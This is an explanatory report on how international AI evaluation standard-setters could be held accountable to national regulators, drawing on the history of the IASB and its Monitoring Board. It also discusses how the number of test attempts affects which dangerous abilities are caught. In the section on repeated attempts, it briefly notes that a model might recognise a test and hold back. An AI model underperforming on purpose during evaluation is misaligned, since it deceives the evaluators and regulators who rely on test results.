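# Accountability of International AI Evaluation Standard-Setters to National Regulators

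## What AI evaluation standards decide, and what it means to hold their authors to account

An AI evaluation is a systematic measurement of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A tester might measure whether a language model can break into a computer network, how often it misleads users, or whether a persistent person can talk it into giving instructions it normally refuses to give. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and regulators have begun to use them as evidence in their decisions.

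An evaluation standard is a published rule for how to design, run, report or judge an AI evaluation. A standard-setter is the private, public or mixed body that writes and revises it. ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards organisations, reserve the word "standard" for documents that a recognised body has approved by consensus. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* follows this usage. But it excludes much of the guidance AI testers work from, which comes from government institutes and groups of companies, so the wider definition above fits this field better.

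By late 2026 European standards organisations and a network of government AI institutes were writing rules of this kind, and a dedicated authority for the most capable models had been proposed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US government call for comments that ran until March 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. A national regulator (a public authority with legal power over firms in one country or in the EU) may nonetheless come to rely on technical choices made by outsiders, some in other countries. Whether those outsiders should answer to the regulator depends a good deal on the kind of choices they make.

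### What a standard fixes

The most visible choice in an evaluation standard is which task to test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the network of government institutes, asks testers to define the ability they care about before they pick any questions, and then to justify the link between the questions and that ability. This link is easy to lose. For example, a multiple-choice virology test measures recall, which is quite different from the ability to help a novice through a laboratory procedure. Automatic marking makes the problem worse because it encourages testers to choose tasks that a machine can score.

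A standard can also settle how much of the model a tester can see. Someone who can only send prompts sees what a customer sees. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must give outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). How much access is enough depends on who might misuse the model. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that if a company plans to publish a model so that anyone can retrain it, the people developing the tests need to be able to retrain it too.

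Test results also depend heavily on "elicitation", the work testers do to draw out an ability by rewriting prompts, supplying tools or giving the model more time. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the length of hacking task at which a leading model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the tester raised the same model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. More effort does not always help, though. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

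Readers can interpret such numbers only if the tester discloses the settings, so a standard normally includes reporting duties. NAAIMES wants testers to record the model version, the company serving it, the settings, and whether safeguards were on. Academic practice is often looser. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published evaluations, marks a paper down for not stating whether a model capable of extended reasoning had it switched on, or whether a model capable of using tools had any.

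The last decision is the pass mark, the result at which someone must act. Many standards don't set one. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), a report from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, explains that technical bodies hesitate to settle disputes about values and may not be equipped to. A developer can therefore comply fully with a standard for measuring risk while the risk remains unacceptable, and NTIA concludes that law or regulation has to supply the norm. But a pass mark means little apart from the testing effort behind the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' own safety policies, gave one policy half marks on elicitation because it listed suitable methods without showing that they matched what a real attacker would try.

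### Ten attempts or a hundred

The number of attempts a model gets at a dangerous task shows how a technical setting can become a policy choice. Suppose a standard fixes this number, and the tester records that the model cannot do the task if every attempt fails. Suppose also that the model succeeds on each attempt with probability 2%, independently of the others. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.98, and all *n* attempts fail with probability 0.98^*n*, so the chance that the test reveals the ability is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

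| Attempts | Chance of revealing the ability | Cost per task at $10 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | $50 |
| 10 | 18% | $100 |
| 50 | 64% | $500 |
| 100 | 87% | $1,000 |
| 149 | 95% | $1,490 |

A tester who makes ten attempts will miss the ability more than four times in five, while one who makes a hundred will miss it about one time in eight. Rarer abilities require many more attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if an ability appears in 1% of trials, a tester needs 299 trials in which it does not appear to keep the risk of wrongly certifying the model below 5%.

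The same arithmetic limits what a tester can honestly report. Neither ten nor a hundred straight failures show that a model cannot do a task. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten rule out only success rates above about 26%, and a hundred rule out only rates above about 3%.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the $10 in the table as the average cost of one run at a limit of 50 million tokens, with no run reaching $60. For a suite of 71 hacking exercises, the size of one that AISI uses, ten attempts at each would cost about $7,100 and a hundred about $71,000. The difference would matter little to a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, but it would matter to a small independent testing firm. These costs also recur with every new model and every new family of tasks. Cost is therefore a weak argument for stopping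 at ten attempts on a single suite, but a stronger one across a whole programme of testing.

A test can also flag an ability that poses little danger. With a thousand attempts, it has a 63% chance of detecting a model that succeeds only once in a thousand tries. Whether that model is dangerous depends on the misuse. An attacker who can rerun a failed hack overnight at no risk needs only one success, but a model that is nearly always wrong is little help to someone who must act on a single answer without being able to check it. If the regulator treats both cases as equally dangerous, the developer may delay a useful product or pay for safeguards against an ability too unreliable to exploit.

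The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts share the same model and usually the same prompt. All hundred can fail together if the instructions are badly worded, or if the model recognises the test and holds back. Attempts can also build on each other. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models resubmit answers up to 999 times within one run, in some runs telling them whether each answer was right, and found that repeated submission raised scores on all five of their main benchmarks. Better elicitation can also reduce the number of attempts needed. If a good prompt lifts the success rate from 2% to 20%, ten attempts reveal the ability 89% of the time. The standard-setter still has to choose a number of attempts, and also has to choose how to prompt the model and whether to allow resubmission and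 feedback.

NAAIMES tells testers to balance the number of trials against their budget and to document their choice, so whoever runs the test decides how many trials are enough. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) surveyed dangerous-capability tests in which one developer reported some results as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Five attempts may be plenty for a task that a capable model usually gets right, but they are close to useless for detecting an ability that appears in only 2% of attempts. A committee can use statistics to work out what each number of attempts will miss, but not to decide how many misses the public should accept to save a tester money, and the people a miss would harm are mostly not the people paying for the test.

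### Accountability as a relationship

If the choice is partly political, it is natural to ask who can hold the standard-setters to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions and proposed a narrow meaning. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the actor is the standard-setter, and the forum that matters most is the national regulator.

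The definition excludes practices that standards bodies like to offer in place of accountability, such as publishing minutes and holding consultations. No particular forum has to read the minutes, and a consultation gathers views before a decision without giving anyone the power to judge the result. A standard-setter that invited comments on its ten-attempt rule, published them all and kept the rule would have been open but not accountable. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences turns reporting into accountability, whether or not anyone imposes them. The consequences can be informal, and they can come from a body other than the one that receives the report, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament punishes those responsible.

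Regulators are not the only possible forum. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, identified seven mechanisms that already operate across borders. Applied to a standard-setter, they look like this:

| Mechanism | Who holds the standard-setter to account | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Its own senior officers, over their staff | Jobs, pay and promotion |
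| Supervisory | States or another organisation with authority over it | Its freedom to act; its head's position |
| Fiscal | Whoever funds it | Its budget |
| Legal | Courts | Its legal authority, or penalties |
| Market | Investors, and the customers who buy or use its standards | Income and custom |
| Peer | Other bodies in the same field | Their cooperation |
| Reputational | The wider public as well as its peers | Prestige and trust |

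The first four rest mainly on delegation, which lets those who gave a body power judge how it used that power. The other three rest on participation, where the people affected by the body's decisions judge it. These groups differ in AI testing, since a handful of governments might recognise a standard-setter whose pass marks shape which models reach people in a hundred other countries. A private body that began publishing standards on its own initiative has no delegator, so only the market, its peers and its reputation can restrain it unless a court or a funder steps in. Those forces favour customers large enough to matter to the body, which in AI tend to be the developers.

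### Four kinds of link to governments

Governments can tie themselves to a standard-setter in four main ways, which they often combine. A standard-setter might, for instance, settle on ten attempts when a regulator thinks ten is too few.

An oversight board is a group of public authorities that supervises a standard-setter's governance without writing its standards. It could summon the chair to explain the number, investigate whether frontier developers had funded the committee that chose it, and, if its charter allowed, decline to reappoint people. It could not change the number from ten to a hundred.

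Formal recognition is a legal act by which a government accepts a named body as the source of standards for a stated purpose. It gives the government most leverage at the start, when it can insist on due process, meaning fixed steps such as a public consultation and a recorded vote. Afterwards the main sanction is to withdraw recognition, but both sides know that a regulator that did this over one number would also lose every other standard the body had written.

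Under endorsement, the government decides whether to give each standard legal effect after the body has written it. The regulator can refuse the ten-attempt rule and accept the rest. But it needs staff who can read each new version closely, and if several regulators each endorse a standard with their own changes, countries end up with different national standards instead of one international standard.

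Officials can also join the standard-setter as members and vote for a hundred attempts before any text is drafted. This is the most direct of the four forms of influence and the hardest to reconcile with Bovens's definition, because a regulator who helped write the rule is poorly placed to judge it. Grant and Keohane were sceptical of informal networks of national officials for related reasons. These networks tend to lack transparency, it is often unclear who delegated power to them, and cooperation among members can become collusion against everyone else. Each official still answers to superiors at home, but this chain of accountability is long and indirect.

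It is unclear whether a regulator holds a standard-setter to account by refusing to endorse its standard. Bovens lists a forum's veto among the consequences an actor may face. Grant and Keohane classify vetoes as checks and balances, which stop an action before it takes effect, whereas they hold that accountability always comes afterwards. They therefore count impeaching a president as accountability, but not vetoing a bill. Refusing to endorse a standard has features of both, because the standard-setter has finished its work but the law has not yet changed. Bovens's reading seems better where the regulator must give reasons and the standard-setter can reply, since a silent refusal only blocks the standard.

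### Accountability is not day-to-day control

Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Control also includes orders, directives and financial incentives that steer conduct in advance. If a minister tells the committee to write "ten", that is control, and the committee's own technical judgement plays no part. The committee is held accountable when it uses that judgement to choose ten, defends the choice at a hearing and loses its chair because the defence was poor.

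Grant and Keohane distinguish between an agent and a trustee. An agent should do what the principal wants, so any departure is a failure. A trustee holds an office with duties and uses discretion within it. A judge, for example, doesn't fail merely by ruling against the government that appointed them. Similarly, a standard-setter that governments treat as a trustee may choose a number the regulator dislikes. It fails if it hides who funded the work, skips the consultation it promised, or picks a number its own evidence contradicts.

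In practice the distinction is less clear, because people anticipate objections. A committee that expects objections to a standard requiring ten attempts may require fifty without anyone having asked. This makes oversight hard to assess from outside. If a board has never sanctioned anyone, it may have been idle, or its existence may have been enough to change how people behaved.

### Whether to have a formal link at all

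The first argument for a link is that standards can gain legal force. Governments often refer to them in legislation, which, as Roberts and Ziosi note, in effect turns voluntary documents into obligations. A committee's view about missed dangers then binds companies and exposes the public to those dangers, and in a democracy one would expect somebody answerable to voters to be able to question it. The second argument is the risk of capture, in which a standard-setter or regulator comes to favour the interests of those it is meant to check. Developers hold much of the expertise, but as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, they have a conflict of interest over tests of their own products. Independent testers who depend on developers' fees have a milder conflict. Outsiders who might resist capture face barriers that include price. NTIA found that buying the formal standards mentioned in its public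 consultation would cost more than $1,700.

One objection to a government approval step is that it would further delay standards that are already slow to produce. NTIA put the usual time for an ISO/IEC standard at about three years. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models can handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would double more than seven times in three years. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 standards experts, suggest that traditional bodies handle settled questions and faster institutions handle the technical detail at the leading edge. The number of attempts surely belongs with the faster institutions, but choosing it would still be a value judgement.

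Opponents of a link can also point out that governments have their own interests. A country with several frontier developers may prefer lenient tests, and a country with none may prefer tests that slow foreign companies down. A body that answers to a dozen regulators faces what Bovens called the problem of many eyes, in which each regulator judges it by different criteria and satisfying one means disappointing another. Answering to only one government avoids this problem but creates a larger one, because every other country then has to trust that government as well as the body itself.

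A standard-setter independent of all the regulators could publish the number its evidence supports and leave each regulator free to use it or not. That position is coherent while the standard is only advice, but it is harder to defend once a regulator writes the standard into law, because doing so endorses it. If the regulator also adopts future versions automatically, it has handed over the decision about missed dangers without keeping any way to ask the standard-setter for its reasons.

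## International accounting standards and their Monitoring Board

In 2002 the EU wanted its listed companies to report their results under one set of accounting rules. The best-developed set came from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London. Such rules determine, for example, whether a bank must report a loss when the price of a bond it owns falls, which can decide whether the bank looks solvent. The EU made the IASB's standards compulsory from 2005 but kept the right to approve each one before it became law. In 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive, also joined securities regulators from other countries on the Monitoring Board, which oversees the IASB's parent organisation. Governments have twice used the threat of rejecting the standards to press for changes.

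### Three tiers

The parent organisation is the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit company that takes its name from the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) the IASB writes. More than 140 jurisdictions rely on them, according to Lugo (2026), in *Is the IFRS Foundation Biting Off More Than It Can Chew?*

Under the IFRS Foundation's *Constitution* (2021), the IASB normally has 14 members. They come from auditing, business, investment, universities and regulation, and full-time members must leave their previous employers when they join. The board must publish a draft of every standard for comment, and when it has all 14 members, it needs nine votes to issue one. In 2021 the foundation created a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which works under similar rules and writes standards for what companies tell investors about climate change and related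 risks.

Twenty-two trustees oversee the two boards. They appoint the boards' members and can dismiss them for poor performance or misconduct. They also raise the money, approve the budget and check that the boards follow due process. The constitution bars them from technical matters, however, and they may discuss a board's agenda but not set it.

The trustees answer to the Monitoring Board, a group of public authorities that forms the top tier. Through it, regulators have power over who becomes a trustee, and trustees have power over who writes the standards, but neither group has a formal say in what a standard contains. A regulator that dislikes a draft can send the IASB a comment like anyone else, or ask the trustees whether the IASB followed its procedures.

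### What the Monitoring Board can and cannot do

*Monitoring Board*, a page on the accounting news site IAS Plus, lists the five founding members: the European Commission, Japan's Financial Services Agency, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and two committees of IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators. Authorities from Brazil, South Korea, China and the UK joined later. Accountancy Age's *IASCF constitution review proposals published* describes an early plan that also included a seat for the head of the International Monetary Fund. That seat was dropped, and membership is now open only to authorities that set the form and content of financial reporting in their own markets.

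The IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board's *Charter of the IFRSF Monitoring Board* (2023) also requires a member's jurisdiction to be a major capital market, help fund the standards, enforce accounting rules properly and be committed to using IFRS. The Monitoring Board has no legal personality or budget. Members take turns as chair for two years each, and the chair supplies the secretariat. All decisions require consensus, so each of the nine members has a veto.

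| Decision | What the Monitoring Board can do | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing or reappointing a trustee | Suggest names; approve or refuse the candidate | The trustees choose the candidate |
| Dismissing a trustee | Nothing | The trustees, by a 75% vote |
| Choosing the IASB's chair | Help set the criteria; comment on the candidates | The trustees decide |
| Budget and funding | Review and advise | The trustees decide |
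| The IASB's agenda | Refer an issue; receive reasons if the IASB declines it | The IASB decides |
| The content of a standard | Nothing | The IASB decides |

The IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board's main power is to approve the Foundation's trustees, and its *Memorandum of Understanding to Strengthen the Institutional Framework* (2023) sets out the steps. The trustees advertise each vacancy under procedures agreed by the Monitoring Board. They then put forward one candidate with their reasons, and the Monitoring Board approves or refuses. It has to apply the constitution's criteria, such as financial knowledge and regional balance, so it is not supposed to reject people for their views on a particular standard. Trustees normally serve three years and need fresh approval for a second term. Regulators therefore cannot dismiss a trustee they are unhappy with, but they can refuse to approve a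 second term.

Regulators can also refer an issue to the trustees and the IASB's chair, for example if they believe that banks' accounts are hiding a new kind of risk. The trustees must then make sure that the IASB deals with the issue in good time. If the IASB thinks it unwise to take up the issue, or cannot meet the regulators' timetable, the trustees ask it to make all reasonable efforts and to explain its position. In its explanation, the IASB must show that taking on the issue would be inconsistent with its responsibilities under the constitution, and a full agenda would presumably not be reason enough.

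The procedure ends when the Monitoring Board receives the answer. It cannot go further because, in a footnote to the memorandum, it undertakes not to influence or challenge the IASB's decisions on standards. By Bovens's definition, the regulators are therefore a forum with good rights to an explanation but weak sanctions. They can refuse trustees or end the memorandum, which either side may do with 60 days' notice.

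### How the EU endorses a standard

The EU's own power over accounting standards comes from its 2002 regulation, which predates the Monitoring Board and does not depend on it. A new standard becomes EU law in these steps:

1. The IASB issues the standard, which at this point binds nobody in the EU.
2. EFRAG, an advisory group that brings together European business and accounting bodies and national standard-setters, consults and recommends for or against adoption.
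3. The Commission checks the standard against the regulation's criteria. It must be consistent with a true and fair view of a company's finances, serve the European public good, and produce information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable.
4. A committee of officials from the member states votes on the Commission's draft law.
5. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, normally have three months to object. They gained this right in 2008.
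6. The Commission adopts the standard and publishes it as law.

Because this check includes the criterion of the European public good, a standard can be excellent accounting and still fail if the Commission thinks it would harm European banks.

The EU first made serious use of the power in 2004, over IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives. It adopted most of the text that November but left out two parts. One let companies value almost any of their debts at market prices. The European Central Bank and bank supervisors disliked it partly because a failing bank could book a profit when its own debt lost value. The other restricted how banks could account for hedges, which are trades that offset a risk elsewhere in the business. Banks, especially in France, said the restriction would make their reported profits swing even when their real exposure had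 not changed.

The IASB and the Commission resolved only one of the two omissions. The IASB narrowed the market-value option in June 2005, and the Commission adopted the new version that November. They did not agree on hedging, and the EU kept its looser rule. Endorsement thus gave the EU a way to bargain with the IASB, but it left Europe with its own variant of an international standard where bargaining failed.

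In 2007 the SEC stopped requiring foreign companies to reconcile their accounts to American rules, but only for companies that used IFRS exactly as the IASB issues them. A European bank that used Europe's looser hedging rule and sold shares in New York did not qualify on those terms. The SEC's condition therefore discourages the kind of departure that European endorsement allows, at least among companies listed in both places.

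### October 2008

The EU came close to using the power again during the financial crisis. IAS 39 required banks to value assets held for trading at market prices and to report any fall as a loss. Banks could carry ordinary loans at cost and write them down only when there was evidence that borrowers would not repay in full. A bank holding bonds for trading that fell in value from €100 million on 1 July 2008 to €80 million on 30 September had to report a €20 million loss for the quarter. If it could have treated the bonds as loans from 1 July, it would have kept them on its books at €100 million and probably reported no loss.

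IAS 39 did not allow banks to move assets out of the trading category. American rules did, in rare circumstances, and European governments argued that the difference put their banks at a disadvantage. On 4 October the leaders of France, Germany, Italy and the UK met in Paris and called for equal treatment. On 7 October EU finance ministers said they expected a solution by the end of the month, in time for banks' third-quarter results. The Commission was ready to remove the relevant parts of IAS 39 from EU law if the IASB did not act.

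The trustees let the IASB suspend its normal procedures. On 13 October the IASB issued an amendment without publishing a draft for comment, and two members dissented. The Commission adopted the amendment into EU law on 15 October, eight days after the ministers' statement. Banks that acted before November could backdate the change to 1 July and so use prices from before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September.

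The IASB gave up consulting on the amendment so that it could keep control of the text. David Tweedie, then its chair, told British members of parliament the following month that he had considered resigning. He defended the decision by arguing that an EU exemption would have been looser than the amendment, which followed American practice and required banks to disclose what they had moved and how that had affected their results.

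*Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39* (Fiechter, 2011) examined 219 European banks and found that about a third reclassified assets. Those banks thereby avoided substantial losses and reported higher profits, equity and regulatory capital. Deutsche Bank reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million for the third quarter of 2008. Without reclassifying, it would have booked about €845 million more in losses, which implies a pre-tax loss of around €750 million.

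Whether this misled investors depends partly on what the assets were worth. Defenders of the change argued that the avoided losses were never real, because prices in a panic reflected forced sales and were a poor guide to what borrowers would eventually repay. Critics replied that investors most needed to know which banks were weak just when the rules let banks report less. The required disclosures should have reduced the conflict by letting readers add the missing losses back, but *Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis* (Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske, 2010) found that about two-thirds of the banks that reclassified did not fully comply with the disclosure requirements. This weakens Tweedie's defence considerably, because the disclosures were much of what the IASB had preserved by acting first.

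### Would a Monitoring Board have helped?

The trustees approved the Monitoring Board in January 2009, three months after the amendment, but the dispute did not prompt the constitutional review that produced it. That review had begun in February 2008, before the dispute, and public accountability was one of its subjects.

Supporters of the Monitoring Board can argue that it gives governments a proper channel for raising concerns. A finance ministry worried about bank accounts in 2008 had no agreed way to raise the matter with the IASB, so it worked through summits and threats. Under the memorandum, regulators can refer the issue, suggest a timetable and demand reasons. Because referrals require consensus, the Commission also cannot make one in the Monitoring Board's name without persuading the Americans and the Japanese, which would screen out a request that only helped European banks.

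This probably would not have changed much in October 2008. The Commission had leverage because it could rewrite IAS 39 for the EU, and the memorandum does not limit that power. A government with days to act and a credible threat has little reason to seek consensus among nine authorities. The footnote against influencing the IASB would not have stopped the Commission either, because it restrains the Monitoring Board as a group and leaves each member free to use its own national powers.

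The Commission can now veto the appointment of trustees, and the trustees let the IASB skip its consultation, so the Monitoring Board arguably also entrenches the pressure. But every other member has the same veto, including authorities that might object to favours for European banks. The vetoes seem more likely to produce cautious trustees than ones loyal to Brussels, and in a crisis cautious trustees could either resist pressure or give in to it.

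A change to the constitution addresses the problem more directly. The IASB can now shorten a consultation below the usual minimum only in exceptional circumstances and with the approval of 75% of the trustees (at least 17 of the 22), and it cannot skip the consultation altogether. A government could still press for a very short consultation, but other regulators and banks' investors would at least see the draft before it took effect.

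Under the Monitoring Board's charter, members are supposed to apply IFRS essentially as the IASB writes them, with exceptions where a standard does not suit local conditions or could harm the public interest. As a further safeguard, the charter allows exceptions or temporary suspensions where the IASB did not follow due process. If one government pressed the IASB to cut its process short, another could cite that as grounds for refusing the resulting standard. This ought to deter shortcuts, but refusals would make standards less uniform across countries, which the IASB exists to prevent.

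The regulators considered taking more power. In a consultation reported by The Accountant, the Monitoring Board asked whether it should have a more prominent role in choosing the IASB's chair and whether its involvement in the agenda was appropriate. The 2023 memorandum gives it a formal role in assessing candidates for the chair, but leaves the appointment to the trustees and the agenda to the IASB.

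### Seats for countries that use the standards

A regulator that imposes IFRS on its own companies has a stronger claim to supervise the system than one that does not. The Monitoring Board wrote this idea into its charter in October 2013, when it published membership criteria and a process for reviewing existing members (IAS Plus, *Monitoring Board publishes revised versions of its Charter*, 2013). To qualify, a jurisdiction must require or permit IFRS for companies raising capital in its market, and IFRS use must be prominent there as a result. A jurisdiction that does not yet meet this test must have decided to do so within a reasonable time.

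The United States fits this criterion uneasily. American companies must use American rules, and only foreign companies may file IFRS accounts with the SEC. The strongest argument for the US seat is the size of those foreign companies. *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reproduces a statement in which the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, put the value of foreign companies listed in the US at over $14 trillion. Companies using IFRS accounted for about 75% of that, or roughly $10.5 trillion. The US position is still difficult to reconcile with the charter's further demand for a commitment to a single set of global standards as the final goal.

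Under the charter, members assess themselves against the criteria every five years, and the others can suspend the voting rights of a member that falls short. If the problem continues until the next review, they can remove that member by consensus. Yet all five founding authorities and the four that joined later still had seats at the end of 2025, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. A membership rule is harder to enforce against a country whose participation the group needs. Expelling the SEC would deprive the Monitoring Board of the regulator of the world's largest capital market and do nothing to make American companies adopt IFRS.

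The funding criterion has a similar weakness. Members' jurisdictions must help pay for writing the standards, but a country without a seat can use IFRS and pay nothing. Lugo found that only about a quarter of the jurisdictions using the standards contributed.

### The second board

The creation of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in 2021 showed how little say the Monitoring Board has over the IFRS Foundation's purpose. The ISSB extended the foundation's work from financial accounts to climate disclosures, arguably the largest change since the foundation began. The trustees can amend the foundation's constitution by a 75% vote after a public consultation, without the Monitoring Board's consent. So the regulators on the Monitoring Board, who can veto a trustee's appointment, could advise on the expansion but had no formal way to stop it.

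The 2023 memorandum, whose parties included the SEC, extended the Monitoring Board's duties to the ISSB, so the board's members had to agree to supervise it. The new charter applied a less strict test to the sustainability standards than to the accounting ones. A member's jurisdiction must be considering their use and be committed to helping its own standards work alongside them, but it need not have decided to adopt them. This accommodated members with very different views on climate disclosure, but it did not settle what would happen if a member came to think that the ISSB was harming the IASB.

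That disagreement came with a change of government in Washington. Paul Atkins, whom President Trump chose to lead the SEC, has a seat on the Monitoring Board through that job. As an SEC commissioner in 2007, he had voted to accept IFRS accounts without reconciliation.

### The SEC's warning

Atkins raised the issue in a speech in Paris on 10 September 2025. Ho's *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies’ Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* reports his warning that without full and stable funding for the IASB, one of the reasons for the 2007 decision might no longer hold and the SEC might need to review that decision. He wanted the foundation to put the IASB first, and said that accounting standards must not become a backdoor for political or social agendas.

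The threat had a basis in the SEC's original 2007 decision, which treated the IASB's governance, its ability to operate independently and the foundation's efforts to find stable funding as significant considerations. A regulator that accepts outside standards on stated conditions is entitled to check whether those conditions still hold, and doing so in public is a form of accountability. But Atkins also attacked the subject matter of the ISSB's work, which was not a condition in 2007 because the ISSB did not yet exist.

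His officials made the financial argument more specific that December. Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards* reported Hohl's complaint that most of the foundation's money went to sustainability standards. The officials also worried about the bodies that set international audit standards, which depend heavily on the accounting profession for funding. The foundation's accounts for 2025 allow a check on the first complaint:

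| 2025, £ million | IASB | ISSB |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from governments, companies and donors | 16.1 | 23.4 |
| Earned income, mostly from licensing | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Total income | 28.3 | 37.8 |
| Surplus or deficit | −1.4 | +2.5 |

Hohl was right about the totals, since the ISSB received about 57% of the income. The figures do not show that the ISSB took this money from the IASB. Contributors say which board they want to support, and some of the ISSB's backers, such as climate philanthropies, would probably not have paid for accounting standards. The foundation told Ho that the two boards were funded independently. Even so, the boards share staff and senior management. Time that managers spend raising money for one board is not available to the other, and the accounts do not measure how that time is divided.

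The IASB also had a funding problem independent of the ISSB. Contributions to the accounting board were falling, which the trustees were already discussing how to address, and inflation had reduced the value of those that continued. The foundation as a whole cut its staff from 369 to 321 during 2025, and the trustees waived their fees. Even after those savings, the IASB had a deficit of £1.4 million, though this was small compared with the foundation's total reserves of about £49 million.

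If the SEC carried out its threat, foreign companies would have to prepare a second set of figures for American investors at their own expense. The IASB would gain no income, and might lose some if companies and governments concluded that IFRS accounts had become less useful. The threat could work only if it pushed other governments and companies to pay more before the SEC acted.

Some Americans wanted reconciliation back for reasons unrelated to funding. Dennis Beresford, a former chair of the US accounting board, told Ho that the two sets of rules were no longer converging and that American investors mainly understood the American rules. Jack Ciesielski, who runs an accounting research firm, said reconciliations had given investors direct evidence of how far results differed under the two systems. More money for the IASB would not address these arguments, and if the SEC ever restores the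 requirement, they may justify it better than concerns about the IASB's budget.

The reforms the SEC proposed in May 2026 included no such step. They concerned American companies and left the rules for foreign ones unchanged for the time being, according to Mondaq's *SEC Delivers On Promise Of Reforms*.

Like the Commission in 2008, Atkins relied on a power that his own law gave him, not on his seat on the Monitoring Board. But the Commission had wanted a particular rule within weeks, while Atkins wanted a change in priorities. He would normally have to consult before restoring reconciliation, which gave the foundation time to respond. His threat was also closer to ordinary oversight, because the Monitoring Board is supposed to advise on funding.

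### Late 2026

Andreas Barckow's term as chair of the IASB ended in June 2026 without renewal, while the funding question was still open. Lugo reported that the foundation declined to explain why. The trustees are entitled to keep personnel matters private, but the chair is their most important appointment, and without an explanation outsiders cannot tell whether they were judging performance, saving money or responding to pressure.

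In an update that month, the IFRS Foundation (2026) named the vice-chair, Linda Mezon-Hutter, to lead the board until a new chair arrived. On 11 August the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced that Sam Woods, formerly the UK's chief bank supervisor, would take over on 1 October for five years. Steven Maijoor, a Dutch central banker who once led the EU's securities regulator, would become chair of the trustees on 1 January 2027. The Monitoring Board's role in the two appointments followed the memorandum. The IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board (2026) said in its own statement that it had approved Maijoor, whereas the Monitoring Board's chair only welcomed Woods in the foundation's announcement.

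Both men have spent much of their careers as regulators, and Woods now leads the board that ministers pressed in 2008 to let banks report smaller losses. His background could make him more sympathetic to such a request or better able to recognise the motives behind it. Either way, he has one vote on a standard, like every other member.

That vote will carry more weight because the trustees have decided to shrink both boards from 14 members to 10 to save money. In draft amendments to the constitution, the IFRS Foundation (2026) proposed requiring a simple majority plus one to approve a standard, or seven votes on a board of ten. The present rules would require eight. The trustees argued that requiring eight votes would let three dissenters block a standard, and that smaller boards could still reflect a wide range of views. They acknowledged that fewer countries would probably have a national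 on each board. Comments closed on 16 November 2026.

The oversight arrangements may change too. In March, the IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board (2026) discussed how to improve the foundation's governance and oversight model, and agreed to continue the discussion at later meetings. It did not publish the options. Any change to the memorandum needs the agreement of every member and the trustees, so either the SEC or the Commission can block one that would weaken its position.

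In August, the IFRS Foundation (2026) approved a five-year funding plan. Donors and governments had committed enough for the ISSB to pursue its priorities through 2031, and it would open a headquarters in Geneva in 2027. For the IASB, the foundation planned to seek contributions from every jurisdiction that had adopted the standards, ask capital-market firms to pay, and earn more from licensing. The IASB could draw on its reserves until that income arrived. Atkins had asked for full and stable funding for the IASB, and the foundation now had a plan to raise it but had not yet secured the money.

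## International audit standards and the Public Interest Oversight Board

An auditor is an outside accountant who checks a company's accounts. Two international boards write standards for that check. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) decides, for example, how much evidence an auditor needs before signing. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) decides which ties to a client would make an auditor too close to judge it. Until 2023 both boards were committees of the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), whose members are national accountancy bodies, so the profession housed and paid for the boards that wrote its rules.

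The accounting scandals of the early 2000s made that arrangement hard to defend. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000 Andersen had earned slightly more from other work for Enron than from auditing it. In 2002 WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited, admitted overstating its profits by billions of dollars. The United States gave a new public regulator the job of writing audit standards for listed companies. Internationally, the profession kept its boards but accepted outside oversight. The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB) grew out of IFAC's 2003 reforms and began work in Madrid in 2005.

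### Two layers

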